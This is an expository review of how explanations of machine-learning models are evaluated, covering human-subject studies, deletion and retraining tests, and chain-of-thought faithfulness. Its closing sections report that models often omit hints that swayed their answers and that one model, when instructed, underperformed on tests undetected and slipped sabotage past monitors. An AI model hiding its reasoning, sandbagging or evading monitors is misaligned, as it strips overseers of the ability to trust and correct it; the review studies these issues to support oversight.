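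The participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 responses across 39 tests. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used tabular data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Only two of the five explanation methods produced a clear gain in any setting. LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a small weighted sum, raised participants' accuracy on the tabular data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71% before explanations. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, from an average of 63%. Showing participants four kinds of explanation together had no clear effect.

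Even the two positive results are uncertain. The 95% interval for LIME's gain runs from about 2 to 20 points, and Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons by type of data and another ten by type of test. If explanations had no effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one statistically significant result by chance about 40% of the time. Because the margins of error are wide, some of the other methods may also have helped without the test detecting it.

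One of their failures involved the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model classed as positive. An edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model switched to negative. One method had explained the original prediction with the single word "bittersweet", whose presence was supposed to make a positive prediction very likely. But knowing that a condition is sufficient for an output isn't enough to predict what happens when the condition no longer holds. After seeing explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13 participants predicted the switch.

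### How large an explanation can be

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used simulation to study what makes an explanation hard to follow. They wrote sets of rules by hand for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. Participants saw the complete rules and some facts about an alien. They had to work out a recommendation, check whether a given one fitted the rules, or say whether changing one fact would change the answer. Leakage was not a concern, because the purpose was to test how easily people could extract the answer from the rules.

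Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed data from the 367 who met their criteria, mainly passing the practice questions. Each additional concept in the rules added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. Each additional line added about one second, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating the same condition in several lines made no significant difference. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, participants were about 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled a concept out every time than when the rules defined it once and then referred to it by name. For example, rules of the second kind could define "unwell" as "coughing or feverish" and then use only the word "unwell".

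None of these variations significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so it makes sense that the difficulty slowed their responses. When people can't take longer, it might cause mistakes instead.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted this kind of link between levels. A proxy measure that only counts rules, like the penalty in Rudin's algorithm, counts a line that introduces a new concept the same as any other line. But in these experiments, a new concept added five or six times as much to the time people took as an extra line did.

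### Noticing when the model is wrong

One of the main arguments for readable models is that people can spot their mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this argument in four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and only some participants could see its weights as well as its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions agreed, with one exception, so they could attribute differences in participants' behaviour to how they presented the model.

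In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimates of the price. People who could see how the two-input model worked were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than other people followed the opaque eight-input model, even though on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's prediction.

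The critical case was a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. People who could see the model's weights corrected this estimate less than people who could not, even though the weights showed the cause of the mistake. A second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels gave the same result.

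The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they heard about the model. In the fourth, half of the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could read the weights again did worse when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people too much information and distracted them from the apartment itself. That is plausible, but the warning might well have helped whatever the reason people had overlooked the bathrooms. It is safer to conclude that a hospital that adopts a readable model should probably ask its doctors for their own view of the patient first.

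The experiments are also evidence against treating simulatability as a general measure of understanding, because the people who best predicted the model's outputs were no better than others at noticing when it was wrong.

### Making decisions with a model

In a joint decision, the model recommends an answer and the person decides. Studies often find that people with an AI and its explanations outperform people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that this proves little if the AI is much better than the people. In one earlier study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Any explanation that persuaded people to copy the AI more often would have looked like a success. In all the studies they tabulated, the AI would have done better alone.

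They therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from the American Law School Admission Test. They recruited 1,626 people and had around 100 in each condition after screening. On the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time, and participants earned an extra bonus only if they exceeded 90%, so blindly following the AI would not earn it. One control group worked without the AI, and another saw its recommendation and confidence but no explanation, which is a tougher comparison than the recommendation alone.

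On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that had most influenced the AI. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but the explanation added no measurable benefit. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve scores either, so the problem was not just in the software that generated the explanations.

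On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a change that the averages hid. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance. Suppose an AI is right on 84 of 100 reviews. Without explanations, people accept 79 of the 84 right answers and reject 11 of the 16 wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 81 of the right answers and reject 9 of the wrong ones. Either way they make 90 correct decisions, but with explanations they accept seven wrong answers instead of five. If accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting good advice, as it may in medicine, the explanations leave them worse off.

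On the book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5% more accurate than confidence scores alone did when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were obvious to people, who may have learned to trust it less. So overreliance seems to depend partly on whether people can recognise a mistake without relying on the explanation.

Bansal and colleagues also tried to reduce overreliance by highlighting the evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People became less inclined to agree with doubtful recommendations, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall, perhaps because a person who rejects a recommendation still has to find the right answer.

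### Preferences and ratings

Forced choice and rating scales are much easier to run than any of these experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe forced choice as a way to quantify whether an explanation looks right, so it measures plausibility. Participants might easily prefer the chatbot's false account of why it advised rest to a faithful heat map. Including an explanation known to be unfaithful would show how easily they are misled. A researcher can also give the choice a right answer by showing people the model's real output alongside a corrupted version and asking them to find the difference.

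The human studies give little reason to use people's ratings of explanations in place of measures of their performance. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". For the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, which is compatible with no relationship. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, one group saw explanations written by a person, with counterarguments when the AI's confidence was low, and another saw only its confidence. In the first group, 70% called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% in the second, but the first group's decisions were not significantly better.

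Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether people's preferences and results on simplified tasks match results on actual decisions. Participants looked at photographs of 24 meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, while in the decision task, 102 others gave their own.

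When people had to predict the AI's answer, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals, but when they had to decide for themselves, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients. When the AI was wrong, though, they did worse with the explanation most of them preferred, answering correctly 48% of the time with ingredients and 63% with similar meals. This difference did not appear in the simulation experiment, where people predicted the AI's answers equally well with both kinds of explanation.

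Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is that a person who has to predict an AI must pay attention to its explanation, while a person making a decision can ignore it. In a small follow-up that supports this view, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as people in the simulation experiment had. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them read the explanations more carefully.

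The decision experiment is also more favourable to explanations than Bansal and colleagues' study. People were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's recommendation, and 74% with both a recommendation and an explanation. But only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations, and they were easier to outperform because they did not see the AI's confidence. Even with explanations, people did no better than the AI would have done alone.

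### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

All of these experiments predate modern chatbots, and most of them attached highlights or weights to the output of a simple classifier. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare studies that used different scales. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found similar differences of 0.64 and 0.23.

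They also found that AI help raised people's scores more in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This does not contradict Bansal and colleagues, because it compares experiments that differ in many respects, not the same AI with and without explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. AI help also raised scores more when the AI was better than the people it helped. In those cases, an explanation could raise scores merely by persuading people to agree with the AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

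*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which people received predictions either alone or with explanations from a language model. With the prediction alone, 24 of 80 participants were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations designed to persuade. This comparison was exploratory too, but it fits the older results and is worrying because chatbots can often argue fluently for a wrong answer.

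Explanations still help in some cases. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two earlier studies to measure how much explanations could add to the information that people and the AI's prediction already supplied. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions about which texts were deceptive. Explanations barely improved their judgments of whether a text was positive, which is unsurprising because none contained much that people lacked. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

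The older finding that explanations often add little to a recommendation has therefore held up fairly well, although they sometimes help. The evidence on overreliance is less consistent. Explanations can make people accept bad advice, but the book reviews show that they don't always, and the meta-analysis cannot distinguish better judgement from greater agreement with the advice.

### Who takes part

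Four of the five older studies recruited their main samples on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and the fifth used undergraduates. This is reasonable for beer reviews, which need no special training, but harder to justify when the conclusion is about doctors or judges. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did, so even the size of the benefit from AI may differ in other groups.

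Bansal and colleagues screened recruits for their law questions, and only 35% passed and finished the task. Such screening removes careless participants but doesn't give the rest legal experience. The opposite mistake is to use people who know the system too well. In a simulation test described in *InterroLang* (2023), four of the six participants were the paper's own authors. Participants also saw explanations of the same predictions they had to guess, so the explanations could have leaked the answers.

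Using lay people biases the results, but the direction of the bias is unclear. Doshi-Velez and Kim suspected that experts might prefer a larger and more sophisticated model if it confirmed things they knew, so a size limit that suits crowdworkers could be too strict for specialists. But experts can have the same problems as lay people. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on mental shortcuts even in medical diagnosis, and a tired doctor could overlook a strange input as easily as someone pricing an apartment.

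But some mistakes are visible only to experts. Noticing that the pneumonia model wrongly treated asthma as protective requires some knowledge of how asthma affects the lungs or how hospitals treat it. A crowdworker who read the same model might see nothing odd, and researchers who ran an experiment with crowdworkers could conclude that making the model readable had achieved nothing.

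## Testing explanations with proxy measures

Most researchers use proxy measures to avoid recruiting people. These measures also let them compare many explanation methods on thousands of inputs and repeat the test whenever they like, but it is hard to know whether a better score means a better explanation.

### What researchers need to know first

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that researchers should normally validate a proxy in experiments with people before relying on it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) recommends checking every proxy against human signals, such as how well people perform with an AI, how long they take or where they look. Few earlier studies of explanations had done this.

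Automated scores can be poor proxies for people's judgments of explanations. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares people's ratings with automated scores for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have produced a different output. The correlations were generally small and varied a lot between datasets. Combining several scores did not reliably predict the ratings better, and adding more scores often made the predictions worse. This is a good reason not to use these scores in place of ratings. It is weaker evidence about whether the scores track understanding, because people's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to what they can do with it.

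People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, so researchers have to check that faithfulness scores give the right answer on models whose workings they already know.

### Counting the parts

The simplest proxies measure complexity. A researcher might count the inputs with non-zero weights in a linear model (its sparsity), the levels in a decision tree or the highlighted words in a message. These counts are hard to compare across types of explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how a model that uses few features compares with one that uses few prototypes, or typical examples. Five blood-test results and five complete patient records give the same count, but the records take much longer to read.

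A more serious problem is that an explanation's brevity doesn't show whether it is true. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, notes that it is trivial to generate an easily understandable explanation with no connection to the prediction. A program that highlighted one random word in every message would score very well for sparsity. Complexity counts are most useful when faithfulness is not in doubt, as with Rudin's three rules, because there the explanation is the model.

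### Deleting the important words

Deletion tests are the most common way to score faithfulness automatically. If an explanation identifies the words that produced an output, removing them should change the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two scores. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its prediction on the full input x, and let r be the words that the explanation picks out:

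comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, which means the model's prediction depended on the words, and, confusingly, low sufficiency, which means those words were enough for the prediction.

Suppose a classifier sorts messages to a clinic into urgent and not urgent. It assigns a probability of 0.90 that "I have had mild chest pain since this morning" is not urgent, and an explanation highlights "mild". Without that word, the probability falls to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. With only that word, the probability is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

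These are good scores. Deleting "mild" reverses the classification, since the model now gives "urgent" a probability of 0.70, and the model is almost as confident when given only that word as it was with the full message. But 0.60 does not mean that "mild" supplied 60% of the model's reasoning. The scores also do not show how the model uses the word. It may have learned that mild symptoms are less dangerous, or only that people who write "mild" tend to ask about minor complaints. It may treat the word differently in other messages. A score of 0.60 would be unimpressive if deleting any other word had the same effect, so a researcher needs to compare it with the score for words chosen at random.

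The two scores can also favour different explanations of the same output. Suppose the classifier gives "My chest pain is mild, not severe" a probability of 0.90 of being not urgent:

| Highlighted word | Word removed | Word alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "mild" | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Suppose a classifier that flags severe cases is given the text "mild, not severe". Deleting "not" leaves "mild, severe", which the classifier flags as severe, so "not" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction changes when a word is deleted. But "not" means little on its own, so "mild" is better by sufficiency, which measures how well a word supports the prediction by itself. Deleting "mild" hardly changes the prediction, because "not severe" conveys the same thing. Low comprehensiveness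 is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a word, especially when the input repeats itself.

Attribution methods score every word, so the researcher must decide how many words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues either deleted the average number of words that people had marked as evidence, or deleted several different shares of the words, from the top-scoring 1% to the top 50%, and averaged the results. The averaged results for one model that classified film reviews are below, with a measure of how closely each method's scores matched the words people marked.

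| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME had the best faithfulness scores, but of the three real methods it agreed least with people. Attention agreed with them most and had the lowest comprehensiveness. Plausibility and faithfulness therefore ranked the methods differently on this one model. Attention scored slightly better than the gradient method on sufficiency and slightly worse on comprehensiveness. On another dataset, in which a model judged how two sentences were related, attention's sufficiency of 0.583 was worse than the 0.487 for random words.

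### Inputs unlike anything in training

Nobody would send a clinic the single word "mild", so the classifier's training data probably included no such message. Its score of 0.85 might reflect the evidence in that word, or it might be an accident of how the model handles very short inputs. This objection applies to most deletion tests.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to label the photographs was evidently still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen images like these.

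The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on the same network and over 2,000 images, using black, average colours, random noise and several other replacements. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method look better by choosing a replacement that suits it.

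Picard and colleagues prove that this happens even in linear models. Suppose a model computes x₁ + 2x₂ for the inputs 4 and 1. Setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 4 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 2, so x₁ looks more important. Adding 0.5 to each input in turn changes the output by 0.5 and 1, so x₂ looks more important. Methods that multiply each weight by its input therefore score better when inputs are replaced with zero, and methods that report the weights alone score better when noise is added, although neither kind is wrong about the model.

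An insertion test works in the opposite direction. It starts from an image made only of the replacement and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable across 11 replacements, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because 80% of the score came from images very unlike real ones. They found that existing replacements either leave useful information in the image or make it unnatural. They designed a replacement for each network that reduces this trade-off but does not remove it.

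### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to rule out unfamiliar images as the cause of a drop in accuracy. A researcher uses an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image by importance, then replaces the top 10% with the average colour. She trains new networks from scratch on the altered images and measures their accuracy, then repeats the process with larger shares of pixels, up to 90%. If the method has found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall sharply.

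They first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless inputs were gone. A faithfulness score needs this kind of validation, though the problem here was very simple.

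On three collections of photographs, three popular methods, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network), were no better than choosing pixels at random, and usually worse. Two other methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, were far better than random. Both make 15 noisy copies of an image, compute a heat map for each and combine the heat maps.

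However, ROAR scores new networks rather than the one the explanation describes, a limitation that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR more as a measure of how well a method finds informative features in a dataset. A new network may also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a heat map covers a bird exactly, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. This could be one reason some methods did worse than random deletion, which leaves no such outline.

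Song, Cha and Seo raise a more damaging objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised and presented at a workshop in 2026). They deleted half of each image in a collection of bird photographs without using any explanation. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. Low accuracy counts as success in ROAR, so the rectangle looks like a much better explanation, even though neither choice of pixels used any information about a model.

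Song and colleagues then blurred the heat maps from real attribution methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. But it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. ROAD is a later variant designed to reduce the problems of deletion tests. Some of the improvements were small, but a team that tuned its method to these benchmarks could raise its score without understanding the model any better.

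For example, suppose a model has two inputs. The correct label always equals the first input, and the second is noise. An explanation that depends on the model will sometimes rank the second input as more important, and when that input is deleted, a retrained model can still predict the label from the first. An explanation that always ranks the first input as more important gets the best possible ROAR score, whatever the model does.

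The same bias may have helped the two winning methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. Some of the winners' advantage could come from the shape of the deleted area, so the original result is weaker evidence for them than it first appeared.

### Randomising the model

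Another test is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. It compared the new heat map with the original at each step. A map that stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned cannot explain what the network learned.

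Plain gradients passed this test, as did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation and a method that combined it with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps barely changed. In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as though the network had learned something sensible about the digit.

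Such maps can look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues produced very similar pictures with an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

The results for Integrated Gradients depend on how the researcher compares the maps. The method multiplies gradients by the input's difference from a blank image, so black areas around a digit stay empty and the digit remains visible whatever the weights are. The maps before and after randomisation look alike if the researcher ignores whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, but the correlation between them falls to zero almost immediately if she keeps the signs. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) cites this reversal as one reason to doubt that failing the test always means a method ignores the model.

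Whether an explanation method passes a test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted the object that each trained network used and gave a visibly different map for a random network. In a photograph of one bird against a plain sky, both maps may highlight the bird because there is nothing else to highlight.

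Passing a randomisation check is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review, describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. For example, a program that fed the weights into a random number generator and used the result to highlight words would pass. Randomisation checks can therefore catch methods that barely use the model, but they can't show which of the other methods is best.

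### Planting the answer

Most of these tests are limited because nobody knows the correct explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark modelled on software unit tests, notes that without a known answer, most scores show only how a method compares with its competitors. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a known answer into the training data. For example, they could add the word "Tuesday" to half of the clinic's training messages and label exactly those messages urgent. A classifier trained on this data should learn to rely on "Tuesday", and a faithful explanation should highlight it.

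*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* emphasises that the researchers still have to confirm that the classifier learned what they intended, and suggests reporting its accuracy or checking its outputs in other ways. Accuracy alone may not be enough. If every message with "Tuesday" also mentions an appointment, the model could score 100% by relying on "appointment", and the researchers would then mark a faithful explanation as wrong. They could check which word the model relies on by testing it with messages that contain only one of the two.

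Planting a known cause in a model is the best available way to test whether a method can find it. Researchers can test explanations of an update the same way, by planting a change between two versions. But planted causes tend to be simple. A method that finds a planted cause such as "Tuesday" might still fail on a model that combines twenty weak clues, which is probably closer to how a chatbot judges a message about chest pain.

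### Small changes to the input

Stability measures test whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Honegger makes stability one of the axioms in his framework for comparing explanation methods. Suppose changing "since this morning" to "since the morning" moves the classifier's probability only from 0.90 to 0.89. If the explanation switches from highlighting "mild" to highlighting "morning", something is probably wrong with the explanation.

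An explanation can easily be stable without being faithful, though. A program that highlighted the first word of every message would be very stable. A faithful explanation may also have to change abruptly when the model's output does. If the same small edit had lowered the probability to 0.20, an explanation that stayed the same would be suspect. So a researcher should measure changes in the explanation alongside changes in the output.

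*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes an explanation fragility index, which is the share of supposedly irrelevant features whose alteration still noticeably shifts the prediction or the explanation. A high value means that the explanation either has missed something the model uses or is unstable, and the researcher has to look at the two shifts separately to tell which. The paper also reports how often altering the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than altering the bottom-ranked one. A method could do well on this measure and still rank all the features in between wrongly, so the paper adds a correlation across all the features.

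### When methods and measures disagree

Explanation methods often give different accounts of the same prediction, but this doesn't always mean that one of them is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a model whose output rises with an input and then levels off. On the plateau, the plain gradient is close to zero because a small change in the input has almost no effect. Integrated Gradients gives the input a high score because it accounts for the whole change from a blank input, and the output rises a great deal over that range.

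Evaluation measures do not settle such disagreements, because they also give inconsistent results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports an earlier finding by Tomsett and colleagues that several popular faithfulness scores correlate only weakly, and that the method that ranks highest on one score often ranks lowest on another. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) describes the same problem in the dispute over attention, where researchers using different measures reached conflicting conclusions.

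Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third score, infidelity, can each reverse the others' ranking of two explanations. Infidelity is the average of

(predicted change in output − actual change in output)²

over many alterations of the input. If an attribution predicts that deleting "mild" will lower the probability by 0.50 and it actually falls by 0.60, the error for that deletion is 0.01. Doubling every number in the attribution leaves the same words at the top, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency do not change. But the predicted fall is now 1.00, and the error rises to 0.16.

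Shanklin and colleagues argue that many such conflicts come from choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open. An evaluator has to decide what the explanation implies about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to that implication, and how to combine the results. The explanation's purpose can settle some of these choices. A patient who wants to know why her message was not marked urgent may care most about which word would have changed the answer, so comprehensiveness is the more relevant score. An auditor who suspects that the classifier dismisses any message containing "mild" would learn more from sufficiency.

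Shanklin and colleagues' case study concerns the notices American lenders must send to explain the principal reasons for refusing credit. A bank has proposed choosing the reasons by ranking possible notices of a fixed length by the average contribution of the factors they list. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting supports some parts of this procedure and leaves others unresolved. This is useful to an auditor, but a bank could still settle the unresolved parts in whatever way suits it.

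Some disagreements also come from faults in the measures, and deciding what an explanation is for will not fix these. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting several measures along with their disagreements, which is sensible as long as the measures have different weaknesses. ROAR and ROAD would not be enough, because blurring the heat maps improved the scores on both, and nobody wants an explanation because it is blurry.

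## Testing explanations of language models

Chatbots have made two more kinds of explanation important. One is the model's own account of why it gave an answer. The other is a label, such as "medical emergency", that researchers attach to a feature inside the model. Both are in plain English, which makes them easy to believe even when they are false.

### The hint test

Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. If those steps are faithful, reading them shows why the model gave its answer. The hint test checks whether they are faithful by adding a known influence on the answer. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue pointing to a particular wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the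 cue.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention the cues. Anthropic tested reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). By Young's account, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

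Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One hint cited a Stanford professor who favoured the wrong option, and another claimed that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. A hint counted as influential only if the answer differed from the model's original answer and matched the hint. The score is

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers.

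Suppose 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30. The rate is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%. The other 70 answers don't count, even if their reasoning discusses the hint and rejects it.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. Models acknowledged a hint from a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a hint about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

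These numbers depend heavily on the judge. Young also used a second procedure that searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. For the professor hint, this procedure gave a rate of 97.3%, while Sonnet gave 53.9%. The word search accepted any mention of the professor, but Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning relied on him. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one procedure and seventh by the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Sonnet as the judge, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. This is not evidence that models have become more faithful, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Young also notes that the provider may have updated the model in the meantime.

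Some switches may also be due to chance. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so an answer that would have changed anyway could count as influenced. With the sixth hint, which added no text and only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, the answer switched in about 3% of runs. With the hint about an earlier answer, it switched in about 11%. If chance switches occurred in 3% of runs, they would make up more than a quarter of the switches seen with the earlier-answer hint, and in those cases the reasoning would be accurate without mentioning the hint. Asking each question several times without a hint would show how often answers change by chance.

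A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but final answers are usually short, and one that omits most of the reasoning will often omit the hint too.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what the test measures, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option C and find an argument for it, and that argument might then determine the answer. A chain of thought that gave only the argument would be incomplete but true. This is a fair objection to reading 25% as the share of reasoning that is faithful. It is less reassuring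 to an auditor looking for improper influences, because the model left the influence out.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, by looking for inconsistent answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is longer than A. If it writes a different argument each time, the arguments probably did not decide the answers. The paper finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

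### Monitoring a chain of thought

Even a chain of thought that is not completely faithful can help developers catch misbehaviour. It only has to contain enough evidence for a monitor, usually another model, to detect the misbehaviour. Researchers call this property monitorability.

Monitorability can get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes escaped notice while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the fuller system card, which describes a "substantial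 decrease" compared with previous models.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. They are therefore better evidence of what Astra can hide than of what it hides in normal use. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, a new version that behaves better in tests can be harder to monitor, and its chain of thought may then explain its behavior less well than the old version's did.

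### Predicting answers to other questions

Another way to test a self-explanation is to see whether it helps people predict what the model will do next. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. Researchers had already run simulation tests on classifiers, and this method extends them to explanations in ordinary prose.

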